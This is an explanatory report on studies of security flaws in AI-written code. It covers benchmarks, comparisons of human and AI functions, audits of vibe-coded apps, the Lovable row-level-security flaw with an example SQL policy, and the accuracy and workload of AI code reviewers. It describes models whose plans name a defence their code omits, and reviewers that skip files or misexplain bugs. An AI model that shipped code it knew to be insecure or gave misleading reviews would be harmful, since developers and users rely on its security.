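Z3 proved a flaw in only 1,055 of the 3,500 outputs, or 30%. The rest of the 55.8% are pattern matches, like an ordinary scanner's findings. The proof shows that a harmful value exists, but not that an attacker can supply it. For example, a program that counts the seats in a theatre will never reach a billion. The proof also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers would do this multiplication with 64-bit numbers and get the right answer.

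Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven flaws they selected, and six worked. One used SQL injection to extract every record from a test database.

They also ran six other scanning tools on a smaller set of outputs. The tools missed 88 of the 90 flaws that Z3 had proved, or 97.8%. One tool caught the other two, but only because the code also contained a text-copying function that it always flags. CodeQL found none of the 90. A scanner-based pass rate could therefore be far too high for code with many arithmetic errors of this kind.

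The comparison was bound to favour COBALT, though, because it used only flaws that COBALT had found. It can't show how many flaws COBALT misses that the other tools would find. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes COBALT. They tested mainly older or cheaper models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, so their rates may be too high for the best models of late 2026.

### Why better code isn't always safer code

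In Veracode's database task, the safe and unsafe answers both find user 7, so both would pass a test that looks up a few users. A model trained with rewards for passing such tests gets the same reward for either answer. Veracode and Compagna both think this is one reason security has lagged, but neither has tested the idea by training a model with different rewards.

Veracode also blames the public code that models learn from. Programmers rarely publish code that doesn't compile, but they often publish code with security flaws, so models train on many examples of both safe and unsafe database queries. This explanation is also untested, and it can't be a complete one, because public code can hardly have changed enough in a year to explain Claude Opus's rise from 50% to 73%. Anthropic probably changed how it trains its models.

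Missing information is a better-supported explanation for the low scores on cross-site scripting and log injection. But agents on SusVibes can read the whole project, and they still write insecure code most of the time.

To test whether models simply don't know about the flaws, Blain and Noiseux asked them for a security review of 89 of their own outputs with proven flaws. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. This probably overstates their knowledge, because the test included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

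A second study supports the same conclusion with newer models. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how the researcher Ilya Kabanov tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from SusVibes and another test, CyberSecEval. Their code worked in 83% to 95% of cases, compared with 44% to 61% for older models. But only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers were both working and secure. In several cases that Kabanov examined, the model's planning notes included the right defence but its code did not.

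Telling models to follow good security practice has only a small effect. In a test by Blain and Noiseux with 50 requests and five models, security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable outputs from 64.8% to 60.8%, or 10 fewer out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change, and Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. With so few requests, some of these differences are probably chance. Kabanov found gains of one to eight points on the SusVibes tasks.

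Asking models to think harder didn't improve security in Kabanov's test, and it halved the number of working solutions. This is reason to doubt that reasoning alone explains why the reasoning models Veracode tested scored better.

More specific instructions worked much better. When Kabanov required a threat model, a description of how an attacker might misuse the feature, before any code, 43% to 49% of the solutions were both working and secure. Adding a security review afterwards raised this to 47% to 56%, although the extra steps took four to five times as much computing. Requiring a threat model probably helps because it makes the AI model apply its knowledge to the task. For the theatre's greeting page, the AI model would have to write that anyone can change the name in the web address, and it follows directly that the name needs to be cleaned.

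### Objections to the tests

Veracode didn't give its tasks to human programmers, so its pass rates are useful for comparing models with one another but can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do. SusVibes can't show this either. People wrote the original flaw in every one of its tasks, but Zhao and colleagues chose the tasks because of those flaws, and the same people may have written thousands of other features safely. A few dozen professional programmers could provide a useful baseline by completing Veracode's 80 tasks under the same conditions.

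Veracode deliberately chose tasks that invite a flaw, so a failure rate of 38% doesn't mean that 38% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Most functions don't build a database query or put text from users on a web page. AppSec Santa's *AI Code Security Study 2026* (2026) tested six models with a different set of requests and found confirmed vulnerabilities in 25.1% of 534 samples. Risky tasks are still needed to find out which models handle them safely, because every model would score well if most of the tasks were harmless. Only data from real projects can show how often such risky tasks arise.

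Veracode also sells security tools. Its July announcement recommends its own repair tool, and Vonk notes that the October report favours a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner over a top model without one. Most of this research has commercial ties. Endor Labs sells security software, and the scanning company Checkmarx funded Kabanov's study. Checkmarx says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

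Those interests are a good reason to distrust the companies' sales advice, but they can't explain the main result. Before Endor Labs started its leaderboard, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at universities, had already found that nearly four-fifths of working solutions were insecure. Veracode has also published results that weaken its own case for buying a scanner, including the rise to 62% in October.

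## AI-written code in public repositories and applications

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared AI directly with human programmers, whereas Veracode compared AI models only with one another. The researchers collected 787,562 functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had published on GitHub, then had AI models write each one again.

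### The same function, written by people and by AI

The functions came from about 34,000 projects and were in Python, Java or C. Improta and colleagues gave three models each function's name, inputs and a short description of what it did. They then ran Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for risky patterns, on every version. The human and AI versions of a function were meant to do the same job, so the results can't be due to people and AI working on different tasks.

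This is the share of functions in which Semgrep found at least one security problem:

| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

The gap is widest in Java, where Semgrep flagged 6.5 times as many functions by DeepSeek-Coder as by humans. But 62% of the findings in that model's Java code were either sensitive information written to logs or debugging code left in place. In Python, the most striking difference was in command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's own commands. Semgrep reported it 13,419 times in GPT-3.5's code and 2,243 times in the human code.

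Among the findings that Semgrep rates most serious, the gap in Java is wider for two of the models. GPT-3.5 had 7.3 times as many as people did and DeepSeek-Coder 10.9 times as many, while Qwen2.5-Coder had 1.6 times as many. In C, by contrast, the three models had between 15% and 56% fewer serious findings than people. Half of all findings in human-written C code concerned possible buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved, and the models produced fewer of these. Qwen2.5-Coder's figures in C are low partly because 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed, so the scanner could not check them.

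The AI functions were also only about half as long as the human ones, so the gap in findings is larger per line than per function. DeepSeek-Coder's Java code had 6.6 times as many findings in total, and its functions averaged 7.6 lines, compared with 14.1 for human-written ones. That is about 12 times as many findings per line, and the equivalent figure for GPT-3.5 in Java is about 4. Improta and colleagues think many of the missing lines were error handling and checks for unusual cases, which makes the per-line figures hard to interpret. Leaving out a harmless line raises a function's findings per line even if it contains no more flaws.

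All of these models were old by the time the results came out in September 2026. Improta and colleagues therefore also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, on 600 of the functions. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of Claude's versions and 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clearest in Python, at 28.0% compared with 15.5%. Serious findings were also more common in Claude's Python functions, at 15 out of 200 compared with 3 for the human ones, but about equally common in Java and C. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about a fifth shorter in C, so length affects this comparison much less.

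The choice of the 600 functions probably made the comparison somewhat unfair to AI. Improta and colleagues drew them from tasks that had caused problems for at least two of the older models, without requiring that the tasks had also caused problems for people. Claude Opus 4.8 was not used in that selection, but AI models tend to share weaknesses. In 63% of the tasks, Claude's code had the same type of problem as the older models' code.

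### Drafts and finished code

The comparison is also unequal because it sets finished human code against AI first drafts. The human functions came from published projects, and colleagues may have reviewed and repaired some of them over several years. The models had only a short description, without the surrounding project, and couldn't run or test their code.

Drafts can contain many errors that never reach a repository. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) draws on a complete record of how Claude models wrote a 21,000-line program, including the conversations between commits. In 14.3% of the steps in which the AI wrote code, it made a real error that the program's tests, also written by the AI, caught before the commit. This figure covers errors in general, not security flaws specifically, and comes from a single project with one user. But it shows that comparing drafts can greatly exaggerate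 the problems in the code people end up using.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared only finished code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and found 19,816 files that people had written partly with AI. From these they extracted the functions and files the comments referred to. A manual check confirmed the AI label for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

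For each piece of AI code, they then looked for up to two human-written pieces in the same project and language. They preferred pieces of similar length from nearby folders, and took them from before the project's first known use of AI. This matching controls for many other differences between the AI and human code. For example, if the theatre project's programmers are careless, both the AI code and the human code in the comparison come from a careless project.

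Mao and colleagues compared AI and human code on more than 50 measures and found much smaller differences than laboratory studies had. Security differences varied by programming language, as they did for Improta and colleagues. Mao and colleagues suggest that the differences are smaller because developers use AI carefully for real work. Developers may also have discarded or repaired the worst drafts before committing any code, which would also reduce the differences. Either way, an AI model's raw output appears to be a poor guide to the AI-written code in established projects.

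### Reverts and the census of 180 million repositories

Another way to judge finished code is to see how often developers undo it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories, to compare AI commits with human commits in the same projects. They measured how often a later commit reverted, or undid, an earlier one:

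| Tool | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Aider and OpenHands are open-source coding tools. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits about a third less often than human commits, and Aider's about 80% less often. They reverted OpenHands' commits a third more often than human commits. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands' rate is higher because people often use it to start new projects, where they try things out and change their minds.

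Low revert rates are an encouraging sign of general quality but weak evidence of security, because developers revert a change when they notice it causing trouble. The theatre's greeting page works for every customer who uses it normally, so nobody would have a reason to revert it until someone found the flaw.

Khosravani and Mockus also looked at the last commit to each file before a person fixed a bug there. If AI commits caused more than their share of bugs, they should appear in that position more often than their share of all commits would predict. They appeared only a third to just over half as often as that share would predict. But the archive is missing many recent commits, so the last commit it contains before a fix is often not the real last one. They call this their weakest evidence on quality.

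The census is more informative about how much AI-written code other studies miss. By late 2025, Claude Code had left traces in 850,157 commits. Searching only for commits made under Claude's own account found 28,154, or 3.3%. Nearly all the rest were made under a developer's name, with a trace in the commit message, such as a co-author line. Some of the 850,157 will be mistakes, since a hand check of message traces from several tools found that 75% were genuine in the earlier data and 91% in the later data, but the gap is still large. The Vibe Security Radar avoids this undercount because it looks for both kinds of trace.

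No single type of record covers all the tools, so counting only pull requests or only commits can make a widely used tool look almost unused. An earlier census of pull requests, AIDev, found 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex but only 5,137 from Claude Code. The order is reversed for commits, with 843 for Codex and 850,157 for Claude Code. Projects usually squash Codex's pull requests when they merge them, which erases the trace of Codex from the commits.

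The census also offers some evidence that the Radar's count rose because visible AI code became more common. In projects with at least one AI commit, AI's share of commits grew about fourfold, from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The Radar's count rose nearly sixfold between January and March. The two increases match only roughly, because flaws take time to be discovered.

### Does any ratio approach ten?

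Apiiro's tenfold figure reflects both the amount of code and its quality, which the studies above measure separately. In this table, a ratio above 1 means AI did worse than people. The per-line ratios are the published number of findings multiplied by the difference in average length.

| Measure | Unit | AI compared with human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security finding, Python, older models | Function | 1.0 to 1.4 | Improta and colleagues |
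| Any security finding, Java, older models | Function | 2.0 to 6.5 | Improta and colleagues |
| Any security finding, C, older models | Function | 0.8 to 1.1 | Improta and colleagues |
| Serious findings, Java, older models | Function | 1.6 to 10.9 | Improta and colleagues |
| Serious findings, C, older models | Function | 0.4 to 0.8 | Improta and colleagues |
| All security findings, Python, older models | Line | 2.4 to 3.5 | Improta and colleagues |
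| All security findings, Java, older models | Line | 3.8 to 12 | Improta and colleagues |
| All security findings, C, older models | Line | 1.3 to 3.2 | Improta and colleagues |
| Any security finding, Claude Opus 4.8 | Function | 1.3 | Improta and colleagues |
| Reverts, Claude Code | Commit | 0.7 | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Reverts, OpenHands | Commit | 1.3 | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Reverts, Aider | Commit | 0.2 | Khosravani and Mockus |

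Two ratios reach ten, both for DeepSeek-Coder's Java code. The other two models had much lower ratios on the same Java tasks, so the high ratios seem to reflect a weakness of one old model rather than a general property of AI-written code.

The result for Claude Opus 4.8 better represents the tools developers use now. At a ratio of 1.3, a developer would have to write about 7.5 times as many functions to produce ten times as many flagged ones. The ratio is probably lower in finished code, given what Mao and colleagues found.

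None of these studies provides a human-AI ratio for security flaws per commit or per application.

### How long the problems last

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed AI-written code after it entered a project. They collected 302,579 commits with traces of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred, or bookmarked. They ran scanners on the code just before and just after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if the problem was new and on a line the commit had changed.

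The researchers found 484,366 problems, but 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which don't break code but make it harder to maintain. Only 22,687 (4.7%) concerned security, and these came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of those studied. Two of the researchers checked 99 problems of all types by hand and judged 14% to be false alarms.

Even a genuine security finding in this study may be harmless for now. The most common kind, with 38% of the total, concerns code that builds a file path from several parts. An attacker can use it to reach other files only by controlling one of those parts. One of the more direct findings is in Microsoft's data-formulator project, where Copilot inserted a user-supplied table name straight into a database query, much like the unsafe answer to Veracode's task. The code stayed for several weeks before a developer replaced it.

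Liu and colleagues then checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of its project. Overall, 22.7% were:

| Age of the problem | Still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

The share of problems that were gone hardly depends on their age. Nearly four-fifths of the newest problems were already gone, and problems more than nine months old were no more likely to be. Developers therefore seem to remove most problems within weeks, while those that survive the first few months seem to tend to stay. But the figures cover all types of problems, and security problems may last longer because they don't interfere with normal use. A problem also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file for another reason.

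AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed, but a growing project usually gains problems faster than it loses them, whoever writes the code. Liu and colleagues chose not to compare AI commits with human ones, because a commit without an AI trace may still contain AI-written code. Their results therefore show that AI-written code adds lasting security problems to well-known projects, but they do not show whether people would have added fewer.

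Claude averaged 0.103 security findings per commit, more than twice Copilot's 0.045. Liu and colleagues did not adjust for commit size, and they think differences in how people use the tools may explain some of the gap.

### Files that credit an AI tool

Schreiber and Tippe, whose files date from February 2024, also had no human-written code for comparison. They collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files containing a phrase such as "using ChatGPT", then removed those where the phrase was not in a comment, which left 7,117. The scanner CodeQL found at least one recognised type of weakness in 861 of these, or 12.1%. In Python files the rate was 16% for ChatGPT and 18.5% for Copilot, and in JavaScript files it was about 9% for both tools.

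They treated everything in a file below the credit as AI-written, but a developer might credit ChatGPT for one function and write the rest of the file herself. The first weakness was typically 43 lines below the credit, and sometimes much further down, so some of the weaknesses are probably in human-written code.

Their conclusion that Copilot is safer than ChatGPT for Python contradicts their own totals. Copilot's 38,697 lines of Python contained 238 weaknesses, or one per 163 lines, compared with one per 229 lines for ChatGPT. They instead report one per 1,739 lines for Copilot and one per 399 for ChatGPT, and seem to have averaged only over files that contained a weakness. Only 32 Copilot files did, so neither set of figures is a good basis for choosing between the tools.

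### Which AI-written code gets counted

Almost all of these studies depend on someone having labelled the code. A developer who writes "by ChatGPT" above a function is unusually open about using it. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that such comments are more common among students and less experienced programmers, whose code may contain more flaws with or without AI. The results would leave out professionals who paste in the same answer without a comment. This could distort the 12.1% figure a great deal, but it matters less in the studies by Mao and colleagues and by Khosravani and Mockus, where the human code comes from the same projects.

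People also give AI different work than they do themselves. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector to look for AI-written code in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. AI had written mostly tests, documentation and the routine code that connects parts of a program, while people wrote most of the core logic and security settings. This division of work could make AI look safer than it is.

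For example, suppose that one in ten changes to security-sensitive code introduces a flaw, and one in a hundred changes to other code does, whether a person or AI makes them. If 40% of people's changes are to sensitive code, people introduce 4.6 flaws per 100 changes. If only 10% of AI's changes are to sensitive code, AI introduces 1.9. AI would appear to be more than twice as safe, even though it is just as likely as people to introduce a flaw when changing the same kind of code.

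The type of work researchers find also depends on where they look. Khosravani and Mockus compared the pull requests and direct commits of one agent, Devin. Among those with a stated purpose, new features made up 45% of the pull requests but only 21% of the commits, while repairs made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Someone studying Devin's pull requests would therefore see more new code, which has more room for new flaws, and less maintenance than someone studying its commits.

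Liu and colleagues studied only projects with at least 100 stars, which have users who report problems and often several people who review changes. *AI Code in the Wild* found that AI-introduced defects lasted longer and spread to more files when review was shallow. The survival rate may therefore be higher than 22.7% in the many small projects that nobody reviews.

Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech worries that AI models repeat their mistakes across projects. Popular repositories also provide some evidence of this, as *AI Code in the Wild* found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects.

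### Applications built almost wholly by AI

Vibe-coded applications lack most of the safeguards that established projects have, because often nobody reads the code before it goes online. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for such applications using traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description. An application qualified if AI made its first commit and at least 90% of all its commits, and wrote at least 90% of its lines. They found 9,041, nearly all of them web applications.

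Deng and colleagues then picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were online and open to the public. Four AI auditors, built from two agents and two sets of security instructions, examined each application and produced 11,150 reports in total. Merging reports of the same flaw and removing flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent traced whether an attacker's input could reach each one and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed those and accepted 1,186.

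These vulnerabilities were in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%. Applications had about six on average, four of them rated critical or high. The most common were broken access control (letting people see or do things they shouldn't), injection and faulty logins. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information. Deng and colleagues also found a command injection flaw that gave them full control of an application's server.

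This evidence is much stronger than a scanner's count because the researchers rejected nearly half of the 2,125 candidates. Other, less detailed checks of vibe-coded software also found security flaws. The security company Escape.tech reported 2,038 critical flaws in 1,400 applications, or about 1.5 each. Deng and colleagues' figure of four also includes flaws rated high, so the two results may not be far apart. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes problems found in a scan of seven early prototypes, such as passwords written into the code and missing login checks.

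But nobody has put 200 comparable human-built applications through the same audit. The four AI auditors, which together used about 40 minutes of computing time per application, might find a serious flaw in most small websites, whoever built them. The 91% is good evidence that vibe-coded applications are usually insecure, but it can't show how much of the insecurity is due to AI.

A comparison with professionally written code may not be the right one for many of these applications. Lovable reported more than eight million users in early 2026 and over 100,000 new applications a day. Many of its users could not have built a website themselves and wouldn't have hired a programmer. Without AI, their applications and the flaws in them would not exist. Even if AI wrote code as securely as a professional, it would still add many vulnerable sites to the internet.

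Deng and colleagues found that asking for an application ready for real use, or using an agent with extra security measures, reduced the number of vulnerabilities, but neither removed them all.

### The Lovable access-control flaw

The best-known case of broken access control in vibe-coded applications is CVE-2025-48757, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Deng and colleagues, the databases behind sites Lovable generated had inadequate row-level security, so an attacker could access users' data without logging in.

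Row-level security is a set of rules in a database that control which rows of a table each person may see. Many older websites don't need it, because a program on the server receives every request and determines what to return. But some newer sites let the visitor's browser query the database directly, so the database itself has to control what each person may see.

Suppose the theatre's booking site works this way:

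1. A customer logs in and opens the page that lists her bookings. Code in her browser asks the database for the rows of the bookings table that have her customer number.
2. The request includes a key that identifies the site. Every visitor's browser receives the same key, so it is not a secret and proves nothing about who is asking.
3. The database should now check each row against the identity of the person who has logged in, and return only the rows that match.
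4. If that check is missing, the database returns whatever the request asks for. An attacker can copy the request from her own browser, delete the part that limits it to one customer, and send it again. She receives everybody's bookings.

In one widely used type of database, the correct rule for the third step could look like this:

```sql
CREATE POLICY own_bookings ON bookings
FOR SELECT USING (customer_id = auth.uid());
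```

The condition in the last brackets compares the row's customer number with the logged-in person's. If the rule contained `USING (true)` instead, every row would pass the check for every visitor.

The person who built the site would be unlikely to notice the fault. When she tests the bookings page, her browser requests only her own bookings, so the page looks the same with or without a working rule. Reading the page's code wouldn't reveal the fault either, since it is in the database settings. *Vibe Coding in Practice* notes that Lovable has an AI security scan that looks for problems and can repair them automatically.

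The flaw also shows how few of these vulnerabilities the CVE catalogue counts. It has a single CVE number, although it affected many people's sites, each with its own database and user data. Most of the 1,186 vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues confirmed will probably never get a CVE number, because they are in small websites that only their owners can repair.

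## Finding the flaws before code is merged

A missing access rule is much easier to fix before a site goes online than after strangers have copied its data. The Cloud Security Alliance's note recommends that companies using AI coding tools scan every commit, block exposed credentials, check dependencies, and record which code AI wrote. It also recommends that people review all code that handles authentication (confirming who someone is), authorization (deciding what that person may do), or cryptography.

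### The five recommendations

Blocking exposed credentials probably brings the most benefit for the effort. A cloud key usually has a recognisable format, so a simple program can spot it and reject the commit without analysing the rest of the code. Apiiro's figures on exposed Azure keys support this check, but it would be worth having even if AI made no difference. It causes little trouble beyond occasionally blocking a harmless commit, such as one with a dummy key in a test. Passwords are harder to detect because they have no fixed format.

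A dependency checker compares a program's packages with a list of known vulnerabilities. Its main drawback is the number of alerts, since a single package can produce dozens. An AI reviewer is no substitute for a dependency checker. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three AI models at Airbnb, and all three consistently missed vulnerable packages because they had no way to look up version numbers. A company can also reject any package that isn't on an approved list, which would block most invented package names.

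The value of scanning every commit depends on how well the scanner detects vulnerabilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, ran CodeQL on 21 vulnerable pull requests that its checks should have covered, and CodeQL identified none of the vulnerabilities. A scan costs little to run, but people have to spend time dismissing its false alarms. GitHub has added an AI scan for languages and files that CodeQL doesn't cover, according to Smith (2026), in *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover*. The AI scan's findings are only advisory, and each scan uses AI credits.

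Human review takes the most staff time of the five. Udinmwen (2026), in *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations*, reported that a third of security chiefs still rely on it before launch. But reviewers are already short of time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of these, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they now more often failed to review code as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often.

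Having people review only sensitive code would save some of that time, but a company first has to recognise which changes are sensitive. At Airbnb, authorization flaws often entered through changes that looked harmless, such as a single altered parameter or a new setting. A rule that sends only login code to a human reviewer would miss these. The case for human review is weakest for cryptography, where models already do well in Veracode's tests, though those tests check only for outdated or broken methods.

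Recording which code AI wrote would let a company calculate the rates per line that Apiiro left out, though it wouldn't stop any flaws. AI signatures in commits are not enough, since they can be missing or misleading. A search for such signatures in *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) wrongly flagged 29 security advisories because two human contributors were called Devin, like the coding agent. A company could avoid both problems by keeping logs from the AI tools.

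### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer reads a pull request, and often the code around it, and reports flaws before anyone merges the change. The 265 vulnerabilities that Yang and colleagues confirmed, mostly by running attacks, are a good test of such reviewers. They came from the public security records of nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, and were fixed between January 2025 and June 2026. Yang and colleagues excluded changes that touched more than 30 files or 2,000 lines.

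Each AI agent received the change that had introduced the flaw, the developer's description of that change and the project's code at that time. It had no internet access and no hint about the flaw. Another AI model then judged the agent's findings and gave credit only if one of them explained the cause, so a warning about the right line with the wrong explanation didn't count.

| AI model | Vulnerabilities found | Findings per change | Estimated cost per review |
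|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. On average, the eight models found 73% of memory errors but only 52% of logic errors, which include many missing checks.

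In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. One nine-line change to curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later release, so the program could use that memory after releasing it. Four agents described this as a memory leak, which is nearly the opposite problem, so a developer who trusted them would have looked for the wrong fix.

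Security-specific versions of the agents had mixed results. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the share of vulnerabilities its model found by 8 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's share by a similar amount, but it typically cost ten times as much and produced 8.4 findings per change.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested models on vulnerabilities from Airbnb's security tickets. Outside researchers, hired testers and the company's engineers had reported the vulnerabilities, and Airbnb had confirmed and fixed each one. In one test, the models reviewed 40 pull requests that had introduced a vulnerability. In another, they searched the code as it was just before each of 49 fixes.

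| AI model | Found in the pull request | Found in the later search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Revised instructions raised GPT-5.5's score on pull requests to 57.5%, an increase of two cases that could easily be chance.

These scores are lower than the best ones in the first test, partly because the models are older and the code and instructions are different. Airbnb's pull-request reviewer is instructed not to report doubtful problems so that developers don't lose trust in it, whereas Yang and colleagues asked most of their agents to report every plausible failure. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't open any files in 12 of the 40 pull-request reviews. It did better when its instructions required a full search, so its low score isn't due only to a lack of ability.

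### False alarms and wrong explanations

Neither study measured false alarms. Yang and colleagues also had the agents review a repaired version of each change, and Claude Opus 5.5 still reported at least one problem in 85% of the repaired versions. Some of those problems may be real flaws that nobody has recorded, so the 85% isn't a false-alarm rate.

Chen and colleagues tested their own AI reviewer, PRGuard, on 50 pull requests that contained a complete repair. It wrongly blocked four of them (8%) when it ran on DeepSeek v4-pro and five (10%) when it ran on GPT-5.5. With only 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. Of 63 vulnerable pull requests, PRGuard blocked 49 with DeepSeek and 43 with GPT-5.5.

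A reviewer can also block a dangerous change for the wrong reason. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable pull requests but identified the vulnerability in only 16. In one real case, a pull request let users of one project access another project's data. A reviewer blocked it over an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left the data exposed.

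CodeRabbit found none of the seven vulnerabilities that required evidence from files outside the pull request. The forgotten service in Apiiro's example was this kind of flaw. GitHub now scans the rest of the repository as well as checking pull requests, according to *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### A worked example of review load

Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests a month, and 4% of them contain one serious flaw that its human reviewers would miss. It adds an AI reviewer that detects 75% of these flaws, like the best models above, and wrongly flags 10% of the other pull requests. A person spends 15 minutes checking each flagged pull request.

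For *N* pull requests, a flaw rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

- flaws caught = *N* × *p* × *d*
- flaws missed = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)
- false alarms = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

| Per month | No AI reviewer | AI reviewer | AI reviewer, four times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flaws that people would miss | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Flaws caught | 0 | 30 | 120 |
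| Flaws missed | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 96 | 384 |
| Alerts to read | 0 | 126 | 504 |
| Hours of reading | 0 | 31.5 | 126 |

If the volume of code quadruples, 40 flaws get through each month, as many as before the company had an AI reviewer. A 75% detection rate therefore cancels out a fourfold increase in code, provided that people check every alert and review the rest as carefully as before. If the AI reviewer detected only 57.5%, as GPT-5.5 did at Airbnb, 68 flaws would get through. To keep the number at 10, it would have to detect about 94%, but all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested found only 91% combined.

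The company may not have 126 hours. If people still had time for only 126 alerts and chose them at random, they would catch 30 flaws and miss 130. The computing is cheap by comparison, with 4,000 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 estimated to cost about $1,760.

Assuming one alert per flagged pull request is also optimistic. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.6 findings per flawed change and 2.2 per repaired one. At those rates, 4,000 pull requests would produce nearly 8,900 findings, which would take more than 2,200 hours to read. Ordinary pull requests would probably produce fewer, because the changes in that test all involved security-sensitive code.

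In the survey by Newman and colleagues, most developers who used AI for reviews thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet they found it no easier to keep up with the volume than developers who didn't use it. This doesn't show that AI review fails to save time, because overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI. One of the measures the developers rated most helpful was moving work back to the author, for example by having authors check a change before they submit it.

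### Repairing code as AI writes it

A company can automate that early check. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 programming requests that invite security flaws. After a model wrote a program, the same model reviewed it separately. Surikov's software added advice about each type of weakness, and the model then rewrote the program. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, counted the findings before and after the rewrite.

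The average number of scanner findings per program fell 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. When the model was also given the scanners' findings, the reduction was 57%. This larger reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the model was fixing the same findings that the scanners would count again. The scanners may also have missed other flaws.

The rewriting also introduced a new type of finding in 15% to 22% of the programs, depending on the model and the method. Surikov didn't test whether the programs still worked, so some findings may have disappeared because the rewriting removed the feature that caused them.

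If early repair removed 42% of the real flaws in the worked example, the 160 flawed pull requests would fall to about 93, and the AI reviewer would miss 23 of them instead of 40. This assumes the reviewer catches the same share of the flaws that early repair leaves behind, but those are probably harder to find, especially if the same model does both jobs.

### Can an AI model check its own code?

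Tests by Blain and Noiseux and by Kabanov showed that self-review works at least partly, but it works less well when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A model that has learned an unsafe way to check permissions may write it and then approve it. Switching to another company's model helps only up to a point, because models miss many of the same flaws. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 vulnerabilities, and 23 were missed by every model. If the models had missed vulnerabilities independently of one another, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of the 23 may be very hard to find. Using several models still helped, as the best model found 78% of the vulnerabilities alone and the three leading models together found 90%.

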